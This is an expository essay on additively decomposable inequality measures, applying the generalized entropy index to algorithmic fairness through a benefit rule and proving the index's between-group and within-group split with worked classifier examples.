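# Additive decomposability of inequality and fairness measures, and its proof for the generalized entropy index

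## Measuring how unequally an algorithm benefits people

An inequality measure is a formula that turns a list of incomes into a single number, which is zero when everyone has the same income and larger the more incomes differ. Economists use these measures to compare countries and decades, and the best known is the Gini coefficient. Some inequality measures are additively decomposable, meaning that if the population is divided into groups, such as by region or sex, total inequality equals the inequality between the group averages plus a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group. Economists began treating this property as an axiom in the late 1970s, and *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures* (Shorrocks, 1980) derived the whole class of measures that have it, under fairly weak conditions on their form.

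Additive decomposability is also used in computer science. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) applies inequality measures from economics to compare how unfair two algorithms are. Earlier work had mostly supplied conditions that an algorithm either meets or fails, and these can't rank two algorithms that both fail. The paper replaces each person's income in the inequality formula with a number, called the benefit, for how good the algorithm's outcome is for that person. The result measures the algorithm's degree of unfairness, and it depends considerably on how the benefit is defined.

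### From a decision to a benefit

Take an algorithm that makes a yes-or-no decision about each person, such as whether to grant a loan. Each person has a true label, 1 or 0, which stands for the outcome the person deserves, and a predicted label, which is the outcome the algorithm gives. Label 1 is the favourable one. The rule of Speicher and colleagues is

b = predicted label − true label + 1

A creditworthy applicant who gets the loan has a benefit of 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. An applicant who would default and is refused also has a benefit of 1 (0 − 0 + 1). An applicant who would default but gets the loan has a benefit of 2, and a creditworthy applicant who is refused has a benefit of 0. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2022), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, explain this ordering by noting that a creditworthy applicant who is refused would call the decision unfair, while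 other people would call it unfair if a future defaulter got a loan. The "+ 1" keeps benefits from being negative, because many inequality measures cannot handle negative numbers.

Benefit in this sense is relative to what a person deserves, so someone who deserves a refusal and gets it has the same benefit as someone who deserves a loan and gets it. The rule therefore depends heavily on the true labels, which Speicher and colleagues assume to be correct. If a bank's records wrongly mark a reliable borrower as a defaulter and the algorithm refuses the loan, the borrower's benefit is 1, the same as for someone who was rightly refused.

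The same paper has an example with ten people in three groups and two classifiers (algorithms that assign labels), C1 and C2. The benefits below follow from the rule.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C1 prediction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
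| C1 benefit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 prediction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C2 benefit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Five of the ten deserve the favourable outcome. C1 wrongly refuses two of them and wrongly accepts two of the other five; C2 makes three mistakes of each kind. In both cases the benefits add up to ten, so the mean benefit is 1. (An illustration in the paper prints C1's benefits with 0 and 2 interchanged. That leaves the total unfairness alone but gives groups 2 and 3 each other's average.)

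Speicher and colleagues also give a benefit rule for each of several fairness conditions in the literature. For equal acceptance rates, the benefit is 1 for anyone the algorithm accepts and 0 for anyone it refuses, so a group's mean benefit is its acceptance rate. For equal accuracy, the benefit is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. For equal false negative rates, the list of benefits covers only the people who deserve the favourable outcome.

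Conditions of this kind belong to group fairness, which requires equal average treatment of groups. Individual fairness usually means that similar people get similar outcomes. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the two can conflict. Equal acceptance rates may require a different cut-off score for each group, and then two nearly identical applicants from different groups can get different answers. Meeting a group condition can also guarantee little. C1 accepts exactly half of every group, so its acceptance rates are perfectly equal, but it rejects two of the five people who deserve to be accepted.

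Speicher and colleagues use "individual unfairness", or "overall unfairness", more narrowly than usual, to mean the inequality of benefits across all persons, ignoring groups. They criticized the older definition, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012. By that definition, an algorithm that releases every defendant before trial is fair, whatever the defendants go on to do, because everyone gets the same treatment. Under the benefit rule, the same algorithm gives 1 to defendants who deserve release and 2 to those who do not, so the inequality is positive. The benefit rule requires true labels, while Dwork's definition requires someone to specify how similar any two people are, which is often no easier than getting labels.

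### Axioms for an inequality measure

Measuring inequality in a list of benefits requires choosing a formula. Economists narrow the choice by listing the properties any sensible measure should have. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, describes the standard properties for measures of income inequality, and Speicher and colleagues adopt the same ones for benefits, under slightly different names.

- Anonymity: only the benefits matter, not who has them. The lists (0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1) are equally unequal.
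- Replication invariance: copying the whole population changes nothing. The lists (0, 2) and (0, 0, 2, 2) are equally unequal.
- The transfer principle: moving some benefit from a person with more to a person with less, without reversing their order, lowers inequality. The list (0.5, 1, 1.5) is less unequal than (0, 1, 2).
- Scale invariance: multiplying every benefit by the same positive number changes nothing. The lists (0, 1, 2) and (0, 10, 20) are equally unequal.
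- Zero at equality: if everyone has the same benefit, inequality is zero. Both (1, 1, 1) and (5, 5, 5) score 0.

The transfer principle goes back to the economist Hugh Dalton in 1920 and is the main ethical requirement on an inequality measure. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* also gives a weaker version, in which a transfer from richer to poorer must not raise inequality but may leave it unchanged.

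Cowell doubts the requirement of scale invariance, under which multiplying every income by the same number leaves inequality unchanged. The requirement is hard to object to if the multiplication is a change of currency. It is less obvious if a whole society becomes ten times richer, since a shift in income shares that people would call a reduction in inequality when everyone is poor might not seem like one when everyone is prosperous. Some economists prefer translation independence, under which adding the same amount to every income leaves inequality unchanged. The problem is more serious for benefits than for incomes, because income has a natural zero, while the auditor chooses where zero lies on a benefit scale.

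Scale invariance and zero at equality can also together lead a measure to rank a model as fairer even though most people do worse under it, which Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) find troubling in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*. Suppose one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Every inequality measure that meets the axioms ranks the first model as fairer, although four of the five people do better under the second and the fifth loses only 0.02. Heidari and colleagues propose measuring welfare instead, which rises with both the level of benefits and their equality. Their criticism seems right when inequality is the only basis for choosing a model, but weaker when it is one measure among several.

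### The generalized entropy index

Many formulas meet all five axioms, the Gini coefficient among them. Speicher and colleagues chose the generalized entropy index, partly because it also splits exactly into between-group and within-group parts. For n people with benefits b_1, …, b_n, mean benefit μ, and a parameter α that the analyst picks, the index is

GE(α) = [1/(nα(α−1))] Σ [(b_i/μ)^α − 1]

where the sum runs over all n people. In words: divide each benefit by the mean, raise the ratio to the power α, subtract 1, add up the results and rescale.

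In the ten-person example with α = 2, the mean benefit is 1, so each correct decision contributes 1² − 1 = 0 to the sum, each undeserved acceptance contributes 2² − 1 = 3, and each wrongful refusal contributes 0² − 1 = −1. The factor in front of the sum is 1/(10 × 2 × 1) = 1/20. For C1 the sum is 2 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 4, so GE(2) = 0.2. For C2 the sum is 3 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 6, so GE(2) = 0.3, which makes C2 more unfair by this measure.

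GE(2) is half the square of the coefficient of variation, a familiar statistic defined as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Multiplying out the formula for GE(2) gives (mean of b² − μ²)/(2μ²), which is the variance divided by twice the squared mean. C1's benefits have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.4, so their GE(2) is again 0.2.

At α = 0 and α = 1 the formula as written gives 0/0. The sum vanishes at both values (at α = 1 because the ratios b_i/μ average to 1), and so does the factor α(α−1) underneath. Differentiating top and bottom with respect to α gives the limits:

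GE(1) = (1/n) Σ (b_i/μ) ln(b_i/μ)

GE(0) = (1/n) Σ ln(μ/b_i)

GE(1) is the Theil index, and GE(0) is the mean log deviation, the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean. The economist Henri Theil introduced both in 1967. Official statisticians still use them. *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (Li and Reiter, 2026) reports that the US Census Bureau put the mean log deviation of household income in 2024 at 0.606 and the Theil index at 0.437.

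### What α does

A small α gives more weight to low benefits and a large α gives more weight to high ones, as the second derivative of the index's terms shows. The index is the average, over all people, of φ(b_i/μ), where φ(x) = (x^α − 1)/(α(α−1)). The second derivative of φ is x^(α−2), which is positive for every α, so the whole family satisfies the transfer principle. If a small amount of benefit passes between two people whose benefits are close together, both near x times the mean, the index changes in proportion to the gap between them times x^(α−2). At α = 2 that factor is 1, so a transfer has the same effect at the top of the distribution as at the bottom. At α = 1 it is 1/x, so a transfer among people at a tenth of the mean has ten times the effect of the same transfer at the mean. At α = 3 it is x, so transfers near the top have the largest effect.

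For example, in the made-up list (1, 13, 13, 13) one person is far behind the others, and in (7, 7, 7, 19) one person is far ahead. Both lists have a mean of 10, and each is the mirror image of the other around that mean.

| Benefits | GE(0) | GE(1) | GE(2) | GE(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 13, 13, 13 | 0.379 | 0.198 | 0.135 | 0.108 |
| 7, 7, 7, 19 | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.135 | 0.162 |

The two lists have the same inequality at α = 2. The list with the straggler is more unequal at smaller α, and the list with the front-runner is more unequal at larger α. Values can be compared only within a column, because each α has its own scale.

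Reversals like this also occur in real data. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the index to recommender systems, where the "benefit" is the attention that a platform's recommendations give to each seller, game publisher or brewery. The paper compares methods on three datasets at α = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the ranking of the methods often changes with α. In the ten-person example, the ranking is the same at every positive α because each classifier's benefits consist of 1s plus equal numbers of 0s and 2s. C1 has two pairs of a 0 and a 2, and C2 has three, so C2's index is one and a half times C1's. The Theil index is 0.277 for C1 and 0.416 for C2, taking 0 × ln 0 as 0.

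When α is zero or negative, a single benefit of zero makes the index infinite. This is a serious restriction when the benefit rule assigns zero to every wrongful refusal. Li and colleagues had the same problem with sellers who appeared in no recommendation list, so they added a tiny constant, 10⁻¹² of the mean, to every value. This makes the index finite, but its value depends on the constant. For C1, GE(0) is about 5.4 with 10⁻¹² and about 2.6 with 10⁻⁶. Li and colleagues therefore leave negative values of α out of their default range and treat α = 0 as a boundary case.

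Software for fairness audits mostly avoids the issue by using α = 2. This is the default in the toolkit AIF360, and Amazon's SageMaker Clarify service uses it too. Both apply the benefit rule of Speicher and colleagues. Clarify's documentation page, *Generalized entropy (GE)*, gives the range of the index as 0 to 0.5, which is true only when the mean benefit is at least 1. For example, an algorithm that gets one person in ten right and wrongly refuses the other nine scores 4.5.

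The benefit rule can matter as much as α. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that a fairness condition settles only the order of the four possible outcomes, and that their values depend on the context. Jin and colleagues use a more general rule, b = a × (predicted label − true label) + c, with c − a at least 1, so that even a wrongful refusal leaves a positive benefit and GE(0) exists. With a = 1 and c = 2, the benefits are 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2. Because the index is scale-invariant but not translation-invariant, adding 1 to everyone's benefit reduces measured inequality, and does so more where the mean is low. C1's GE(2) falls from 0.2 to 0.05. A third classifier for the same ten people, which wrongly refuses three of them and classifies the other seven correctly, has a GE(2) of 0.214 under the original rule, slightly higher than C1's. Under the shifted rule its GE(2) is 0.036,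 which is lower than C1's, so the ranking reverses.

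## What additive decomposability requires

Unlike the Gini coefficient, the generalized entropy index can be split exactly. This split goes back to Henri Theil, who published it for the Theil index and the mean log deviation in 1967. About a decade later, the economists François Bourguignon, Anthony Shorrocks and Frank Cowell turned Theil's formulas into axioms and worked out which measures satisfy them.

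*The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, 2010) covers this history alongside that of poverty measurement, where applied work created a similar demand. In a 1977 study of Malaysia, Sudhir Anand wanted a profile of poverty by subgroup. The measure Amartya Sen had proposed a year earlier does not break down by subgroup, so Anand went back to the headcount ratio, the fraction of people who are poor. Decomposing the headcount ratio takes only one term, because the national rate is the population-weighted average of the regional rates. Decomposing an inequality measure takes a second term, because incomes can be equal within each of two regions and still differ between them.

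### Aggregation, then addition

In *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*, Bourguignon (1979) calls a measure decomposable if it splits exactly in this way. This property depends on two simpler requirements, aggregativity and additivity.

Suppose each branch of a bank reports the number of its loan applicants, their mean benefit, and the inequality of their benefits. A measure is aggregative if these numbers are enough to compute the inequality among all the applicants, however one divides them among branches.

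Aggregativity already determines the between-group component. If every group's inequality is set to zero while its size and mean stay the same, the formula must return the inequality of the smoothed distribution, in which everyone has their group's mean benefit. The within-group component is the rest of the total, which is the amount by which inequality would fall if everyone received their group's mean benefit.

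A measure is additive if the groups' contributions always sum to the within-group component. A group's contribution is the fall in total inequality when all its members, and nobody else, move to the group's mean.

In the ten-person example, classifier C1 gives benefits of (1, 1) to group 1, (1, 0, 2, 2) to group 2 and (1, 1, 1, 0) to group 3, so the group means are 1, 1.25 and 0.75. Group 1 is already equal and contributes nothing to the inequality. The table shows how equalizing the other groups changes the variance and its square root, the standard deviation.

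| Change to C1's benefits | Variance | Fall | Standard deviation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | | 0.632 | |
| Equalize group 2 only | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.354 | 0.279 |
| Equalize group 3 only | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.570 | 0.062 |
| Equalize every group | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.224 | 0.409 |

The variance is additive, and the groups' contributions of 0.275 and 0.075 sum to its within-group component of 0.35. For the standard deviation, the contributions sum to 0.341 but the within-group component is 0.409, so 0.068 is not attributed to any group. The standard deviation is still aggregative because it is the square root of the variance, which can be computed from the groups' figures.

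### Where the weights come from

Together the two requirements leave one possible form for the total. Take two groups with fixed sizes and means, so that total inequality T depends only on their inequality values I₁ and I₂. Additivity then means that

[T(I₁, I₂) − T(0, I₂)] + [T(I₁, I₂) − T(I₁, 0)] = T(I₁, I₂) − T(0, 0)

with the two contributions on the left and the within-group component on the right. Rearranging gives

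T(I₁, I₂) = T(0, 0) + [T(I₁, 0) − T(0, 0)] + [T(0, I₂) − T(0, 0)]

This is the sum of the between-group component, a term that depends only on group 1's inequality, and a term that depends only on group 2's inequality. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of groups.

Each group's term must also be proportional to the group's inequality. Suppose a group consists of two parts with the same mean. There is no inequality between the parts, so the group's inequality is a sum u + v, with u coming from one part and v from the other. An analyst can treat the group as a single unit, which adds h(u + v) to the total, where h is a function still to be found. The analyst can also treat the parts as separate groups, each of which adds a term of its own. The smoothed distribution is the same both ways, so the results must agree, and this is possible only if h(u + v) = h(u) + h(v). A continuous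 function with this property just multiplies its input by a constant. That constant is the within-group weight w, and the total becomes

total inequality = Σ w_g × I_g + inequality of the smoothed distribution

where the sum runs over the groups g.

So far, a group's weight could depend on the sizes and means of all the other groups. But merging the other groups into one changes neither total inequality nor the effect of group g's inequality on it. The weight can therefore depend only on the group's own size and mean and on those of the whole population.

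Nested groups restrict the weights further. If a town lies in a region of a country, a rise in the town's inequality must change the national figure by the same amount whether the analyst calculates the change directly or through the region. The town's weight in the country is therefore its weight in the region times the region's weight in the country. This makes every weight a ratio, θ(group)/θ(population), where θ is some function of size and mean. Fine (2019), in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, gives this ratio when restating Shorrocks's 1980 theorem. For the variance, θ is the number of people.

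Under scale invariance and replication invariance, only two quantities can still matter: the group's population share p, and its relative mean r, which is the group mean divided by the overall mean. Now cut a group into two identical copies of the same list, replicating the whole population first if the group does not divide evenly. Each copy has the same mean and the same inequality as the group, and there is no inequality between them, so their weights must add up to the group's weight. Half the population share therefore carries half the weight, and the same argument works for any other fraction. Hence

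w = p × f(r)

for some function f. A group that makes up the entire population must have a weight of 1, so f(1) = 1. The uniqueness theorems go on to show that f is a power of r, and the exponent is the parameter α.

### What the equation rules out and what it allows

The equation must hold for every partition, including those whose groups are of no interest. Ten people can be partitioned in 115,975 ways. For example, dividing C1's applicants by whether they deserve the loan gives two groups of five, with mean benefits of 0.6 and 1.4. The total variance of 0.4 then splits into 0.16 between groups and 0.24 within them, compared with 0.05 and 0.35 for the original three groups.

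The axiom constrains measures only in populations of three or more, as Komarova (2026) points out in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*. Two people can only be split into groups of one. Neither group has any inequality inside it, and the smoothed distribution is the same as the original, so every measure satisfies the axiom. With three people, the only partition worth testing is a pair and a single person.

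Suppose the pair have benefits of 1 and 3, and the third person has either 2 or 20. Equalizing the pair lowers the mean log deviation by 0.096 in both cases, because the pair's weight is its share of the population, which is two thirds. It lowers the Theil index by 0.087 when the third person has 2 but by only 0.022 when that person has 20, because the pair's weight is its share of all benefits, which drops from two thirds to one sixth. Other people's benefits can therefore change how much a group's inequality counts, but only by changing the group's weight.

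The weights may depend only on group sizes and means, not on how benefits vary within the groups. Without this limit, the equation would rule out almost no measures, because an analyst could compute the total and the between-group component of nearly any measure and then choose weights that make up the difference. The equation also cannot include a residual term, since any measure can be split into between-group, within-group and residual parts if the residual can take any value.

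The weights need not sum to 1, so the within-group component is not always a weighted average of the groups' inequality values. For GE(2), a group's weight is p × r². C1's three groups have weights of 0.2, 0.625 and 0.225, which sum to 1.05. Bourguignon proved that the Theil index and the mean log deviation are the only decomposable measures whose weights sum to a constant.

Scale invariance is not part of the axiom either. The variance splits exactly, with population shares as weights, but multiplying every benefit by 10 multiplies the variance and both parts of its split by 100. For this reason, Subramanian (2004), in *Indicators of Inequality and Poverty*, sets the variance aside as a measure of income inequality. The objection is weaker for benefits. Adding 1 to everyone's benefit cut C1's GE(2) from 0.2 to 0.05, but it leaves the variance at 0.4. An auditor who considers the zero of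 the benefit scale arbitrary, but not its unit, has some reason to prefer the variance.

Decomposability also depends on what "equalizing" a group means. Giving every member the arithmetic mean seems natural because it keeps the group's total fixed. Foster and Shneyerov (1999), in *A general class of additively decomposable inequality measures*, replace the arithmetic mean with a generalized mean, a family that also includes the geometric mean, and characterize the larger class of measures that then split exactly. This class includes the variance of the logarithms of incomes, which splits exactly if each member gets the group's geometric mean, because the variance of any list splits exactly and the logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms. However, the variance of logarithms violates the transfer principle, so a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one can raise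 it.

### Subgroup consistency

Subgroup consistency is a weaker requirement than additive decomposability. It requires total inequality to rise whenever inequality rises in one group and falls in none, with group sizes and means fixed, but it does not prescribe a formula for the total. Examples from inequality analysis suggested the idea. It entered the poverty literature after James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke submitted a paper on additively decomposable poverty measures and a referee asked for a conceptual justification for the decomposability. They added a version of subgroup consistency to the final draft, which appeared in 1984.

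For inequality, the condition on means is necessary. Suppose we use GE(2) to measure inequality across two groups with benefits (1, 1) and (5, 5). If one member's benefit in the first group rises from 1 to 3, inequality appears in a group that had none, and the other group does not change. But total inequality falls from 0.222 to 0.112, because the first group's mean has moved closer to the second's.

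Every additively decomposable measure that obeys the transfer principle is subgroup consistent. When group sizes and means are fixed, the smoothed distribution and the weights do not change, and because the weights are positive, a rise in one group's inequality must raise the total. Some subgroup consistent measures are not additively decomposable. The standard deviation is subgroup consistent because it rises whenever the variance does, but its contributions do not sum to the total. The Atkinson measures are also subgroup consistent without being additively decomposable, according to *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*.

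Additive decomposability requires little more than subgroup consistency. Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, proved that every aggregative measure is a monotonic transformation of an additively decomposable one, as the standard deviation is of the variance. A continuous measure that is subgroup consistent must be aggregative. Suppose it were not. Then two populations could match in the size, mean and inequality of every group but differ in overall inequality. By subgroup consistency, even a tiny increase in one group's inequality in the population with the lower total would have to raise that total above the other, which is impossible if the measure is continuous. So every continuous, subgroup consistent measure ranks algorithms in the same order as some additively decomposable measure. Additivity adds only a choice of scale, the one on which the groups'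 contributions sum exactly.

### Objections to both axioms

If the two axioms allow the same rankings, an objection to subgroup consistency is also an objection to additive decomposability. In their survey in the 1997 edition of Sen's *On Economic Inequality*, Sen and James Foster raise the objection that the way inequality inside one group matters may depend on what people outside the group have.

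For example, suppose four outsiders join a group of four people whose values are either (1, 13, 13, 13) or (7, 7, 7, 19), the two lists that illustrated the effect of α. If the outsiders have 13 each, the first list gives a population with seven people at 13 and one at 1, while the second gives a population with people at 7, 13 and 19. Someone could reasonably find the second population more unequal. If the outsiders have 7 each, the second list gives seven people at 7 and one at 19, while the first gives people at 1, 7 and 13. The same person might now find the first population more unequal.

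A subgroup-consistent measure cannot match both judgments. The group has the same size and mean throughout, so the list that is more unequal on its own must give the higher total inequality, whatever people outside the group have. In the generalized entropy family, α alone determines which list is more unequal, and the two always tie at α = 2. The Gini coefficient matches both judgments, but it violates both axioms.

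Sen further objected in 2006 that subgroup consistency applies to all partitions of a population, "whether salient or not", so a division by odd and even birthdays has the same standing as one by caste. Foster and colleagues reply that this argument depends on rejecting any measure that uses only incomes, without regard to who has them. They therefore read it as a case for measuring poverty in several dimensions, not as an argument against subgroup consistency itself. This seems a fair answer to the point about salience, since an anonymous measure has no information about which groups are salient. It does not address the eight-person example, which uses only a single list of benefits and treats everyone alike.

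Subramanian (2004), in *Social Groups and Economic Poverty*, shows that anonymity conflicts sharply with concern for particular groups. Suppose the poverty line is 50, the poor members of a disadvantaged group have incomes of 10 and 20, and the poor members of a better-off group have incomes of 30 and 40. Swapping the 20 and the 30 makes poverty more equal between the groups, and Subramanian thinks a measure should be able to count this as an improvement. But the swap leaves the list of incomes unchanged, so every anonymous measure keeps the same value. Subramanian concludes, as Sen did in 1970 from impossibility results in social choice theory, that we should be wary of "absolute principles" meant for every situation.

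The same thing happens with benefits. If someone with a benefit of 2 in C1's group 2 trades places with someone with a benefit of 1 in group 3, all three groups have a mean of 1. The variance stays at 0.4, but its between-group component drops from 0.05 to zero. An auditor who thinks gaps between groups are worse than other gaps cannot express this through the total, but can report the two components separately and weight them differently.

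Practical needs like this are the best argument for the axioms. James Foster argued in 1984 that evaluating subgroups does not always require decomposability, but that measuring how much each subgroup contributes to the total does. Subgroup and overall results can also contradict each other. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes a country with two equal-sized regions in which poverty has fallen in both but risen nationally, perhaps only because of the way the analyst measures it. If every branch of a bank reduced inequality among its applicants, with the branch means unchanged, and the overall figure rose, the head office would have the same problem and could not tell the branches what they should have done instead.

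This justifies the axioms only as conditions on a useful report, which is a weaker claim than that inequality itself has this structure. It also covers only the partitions along which somebody reports or acts, while the uniqueness theorems assume the axioms hold for all partitions. This gap matters for an auditor who reports only by branch. It is smaller for one who reports by branch, sex, age, ethnicity and every combination of these, because many more partitions are in use and the auditor may not know in advance which ones a regulator or court will ask about.

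## Proof that the generalized entropy index decomposes

For a measure that ignores scale and population size, additive decomposability leaves each group a within-group weight of the form p × f(r), where p is the group's population share and r its relative mean. The generalized entropy index satisfies the axiom with f(r) = r^α. For α other than 0 and 1, the claim is that every partition gives

GE(α) = Σ p_g r_g^α GE_g(α) + [1/(α(α−1))] × (Σ p_g r_g^α − 1)

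Both sums run over the groups. Group g has n_g members and mean benefit μ_g, with p_g = n_g/n and r_g = μ_g/μ. GE_g(α) is the index computed for group g alone, dividing each member's benefit by the group's mean instead of the overall mean. The first sum is the within-group component, and the rest is the between-group component.

### The proof for α other than 0 and 1

Take a person i in group g, and assume for now that the group's mean is positive. Multiplying and dividing by μ_g changes nothing, so

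b_i/μ = (b_i/μ_g) × (μ_g/μ) = (b_i/μ_g) × r_g

Raise both sides to the power α and add up over the members of the group. The factor r_g is the same for every member, so it comes out of the sum:

Σ (b_i/μ)^α = r_g^α × Σ (b_i/μ_g)^α

The sum on the right already appears in the group's own index. By definition,

GE_g(α) = [1/(n_g α(α−1))] × [Σ (b_i/μ_g)^α − n_g]

where the n_g comes from subtracting 1 once for each member. Solving for the sum gives n_g [1 + α(α−1) GE_g(α)], and substituting this into the previous line gives

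Σ (b_i/μ)^α = n_g r_g^α [1 + α(α−1) GE_g(α)]

We sum over all the groups. Everyone is in exactly one group, so the left side becomes the sum over the whole population. We then subtract n from both sides and divide by nα(α−1), which makes the left side GE(α). On the right, n_g/n is p_g, and the factor α(α−1) cancels in the terms that contain GE_g(α). The result is the formula at the start.

We still have to check that the second part of the formula is the inequality of the smoothed distribution. In that distribution, all n_g people in each group g have the benefit μ_g. The benefits add up to Σ n_g μ_g = nμ, so the mean is still μ, and the ratio of each benefit in group g to the mean is r_g. Putting these ratios into the definition of GE(α) gives [1/(nα(α−1))] × (Σ n_g r_g^α − n), which is the second part.

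A group in which everyone has a benefit of zero needs separate treatment, because the first step divides by the group's mean, which is zero. If α is positive, such a group adds nothing to the sum of the (b_i/μ)^α, and r_g^α is also zero. The formula therefore holds if we define the group's own inequality as zero.

### The Theil index and the mean log deviation

The general formula divides by zero at α = 1 and α = 0, but the same factorization works there, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. At α = 1, each person's term in the index becomes

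(b_i/μ) ln(b_i/μ) = r_g × (b_i/μ_g) ln(b_i/μ_g) + r_g ln(r_g) × (b_i/μ_g)

Adding up over the group turns the first part into n_g r_g GE_g(1). In the second part, the ratios b_i/μ_g add up to n_g, because they average to 1. Dividing by n and adding up over the groups gives

GE(1) = Σ p_g r_g GE_g(1) + Σ p_g r_g ln(r_g)

At α = 0 each person's term is ln(μ/b_i) = ln(μ_g/b_i) + ln(μ/μ_g). The first part averages to the group's own mean log deviation, and the second is the same for every member, so

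GE(0) = Σ p_g GE_g(0) + Σ p_g ln(1/r_g)

In both formulas the second sum is again the index of the smoothed distribution. The weights p_g r_g and p_g equal p_g r_g^α for α = 1 and α = 0, respectively.

### The split for the two classifiers

In the ten-person example, C1 gives the three groups benefits of (1, 1), (1, 0, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 0), and C2 gives them (0, 2), (2, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 1, 1). The overall mean is 1 in both cases. The table shows the within-group component at α = 2.

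| Classifier | Group | Share p | Relative mean r | Weight p × r² | Own GE(2) | Weight × GE(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C1 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.22 | 0.1375 |
| C1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.1667 | 0.0375 |
| C2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| C2 | 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

C1's within-group component is 0.1375 + 0.0375 = 0.175. Its between-group component is half of (0.2 + 0.625 + 0.225 − 1), which is 0.025, so the total is 0.2. In C2 every group has the same mean, so the between-group component is 0 and the within-group component equals the total, 0.3.

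C2 has a between-group component of zero and C1 does not, even though C1 accepts half of each group while C2 accepts 50%, 25% and 75%. Under this benefit rule, a group's mean benefit is its acceptance rate minus the share of its members who deserve acceptance, plus 1. Those shares are also 50%, 25% and 75%, so C2 accepts as many members of each group as deserve it, though mostly the wrong ones. Jin and colleagues prove that the between-group component is zero whenever wrongful refusals and undeserved acceptances each make up the same fraction of every group, and they note that the converse fails. C2 is an example, because each kind of mistake affects half of group 1 but only a quarter of groups 2 and 3, and the two kinds still cancel within every group.

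At α = 1, C1's groups have Theil indices of 0, 0.3314 and 0.2877, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The within-group component is 0.1657 + 0.0863 = 0.2520. The between-group component is 0.5 × ln(1.25) + 0.3 × ln(0.75) = 0.1116 − 0.0863 = 0.0253, so the total is 0.2773.

A negative term in the between-group sum, such as group 3's here, does not mean that the group reduces unfairness, because the axiom fixes the between-group component as a whole but not how to divide it among the groups. At α = 2, the formula gives group 2 a term of 0.1125 and group 3 a term of −0.0875, which add up to 0.025. This total is also half the variance of the group means, and in that form groups 2 and 3 each contribute 0.0125.

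C1 has no finite split at α = 0, because two people have a benefit of zero. Under the shifted rule that gives benefits of 1, 2 and 3, the group means are 2, 2.25 and 1.75. The within-group component is 0.4 × 0.0883 + 0.4 × 0.0398 = 0.0512, the between-group component is 0.0063, and the total is 0.0575.

### A second proof, from averages

The algebra shows that the index splits, but it doesn't make clear why the weights contain a power of r. A shorter argument does. GE(α) is the average over all people of φ(b_i/μ), where φ(x) = (x^α − 1)/(α(α−1)). The average over a population always equals the average of the group averages, with each group weighted by its population share. Probability theorists call this the law of total expectation. So, for any partition,

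GE(α) = Σ p_g × (average of φ(b_i/μ) within group g)

This isn't yet the decomposition, because the group averages compare each member with the overall mean μ, and a group's own inequality compares each member with μ_g. To change from one to the other, write x for b_i/μ_g, so that b_i/μ = r_g x. The function φ satisfies

φ(r x) = r^α φ(x) + φ(r)

which is easy to check by multiplying out. Averaging over the group turns φ(x) into GE_g(α) and leaves φ(r_g) as it is. The group's average is therefore r_g^α GE_g(α) + φ(r_g), and weighting these averages by population share gives both components. The case α = 0 works in the same way with φ(x) = −ln(x). At α = 1, φ(x) is x ln(x) and the identity is φ(r x) = r φ(x) + x φ(r), in which the extra x averages to 1.

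Much of this would work for any convex function φ, meaning one whose graph curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of φ over a group is at least the value of φ at the group's mean. The total therefore always splits into the average of φ(r_g), which is the inequality of the smoothed distribution, and a non-negative gap for each group. Powers are special because the gap equals the group's own inequality times a factor that depends only on r_g. The measure GE(2) + GE(3) is also the average of a convex function, but its gap for group g is r_g² GE_g(2) + r_g³ GE_g(3). The sum GE_g(2) + GE_g(3) and r_g do not determine this gap.

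The factor r^α comes from scale invariance. Suppose an analyst doesn't divide benefits by the mean and uses

D = (average of b^α − μ^α)/(α(α−1))

which at α = 2 is half the variance. D splits exactly with plain population shares as weights. GE(α) is D/μ^α, and a group's own index is D_g/μ_g^α, because the group has its own mean. When the group enters the population total, its D_g needs the population's divisor μ^α, and D_g/μ^α = r_g^α × GE_g(α). The factor r_g^α undoes a division by the group's mean and replaces it with a division by the overall mean. That is why C1's variance splits into 0.05 and 0.35, with weights that ignore the group means, and its GE(2) into exactly half of each.

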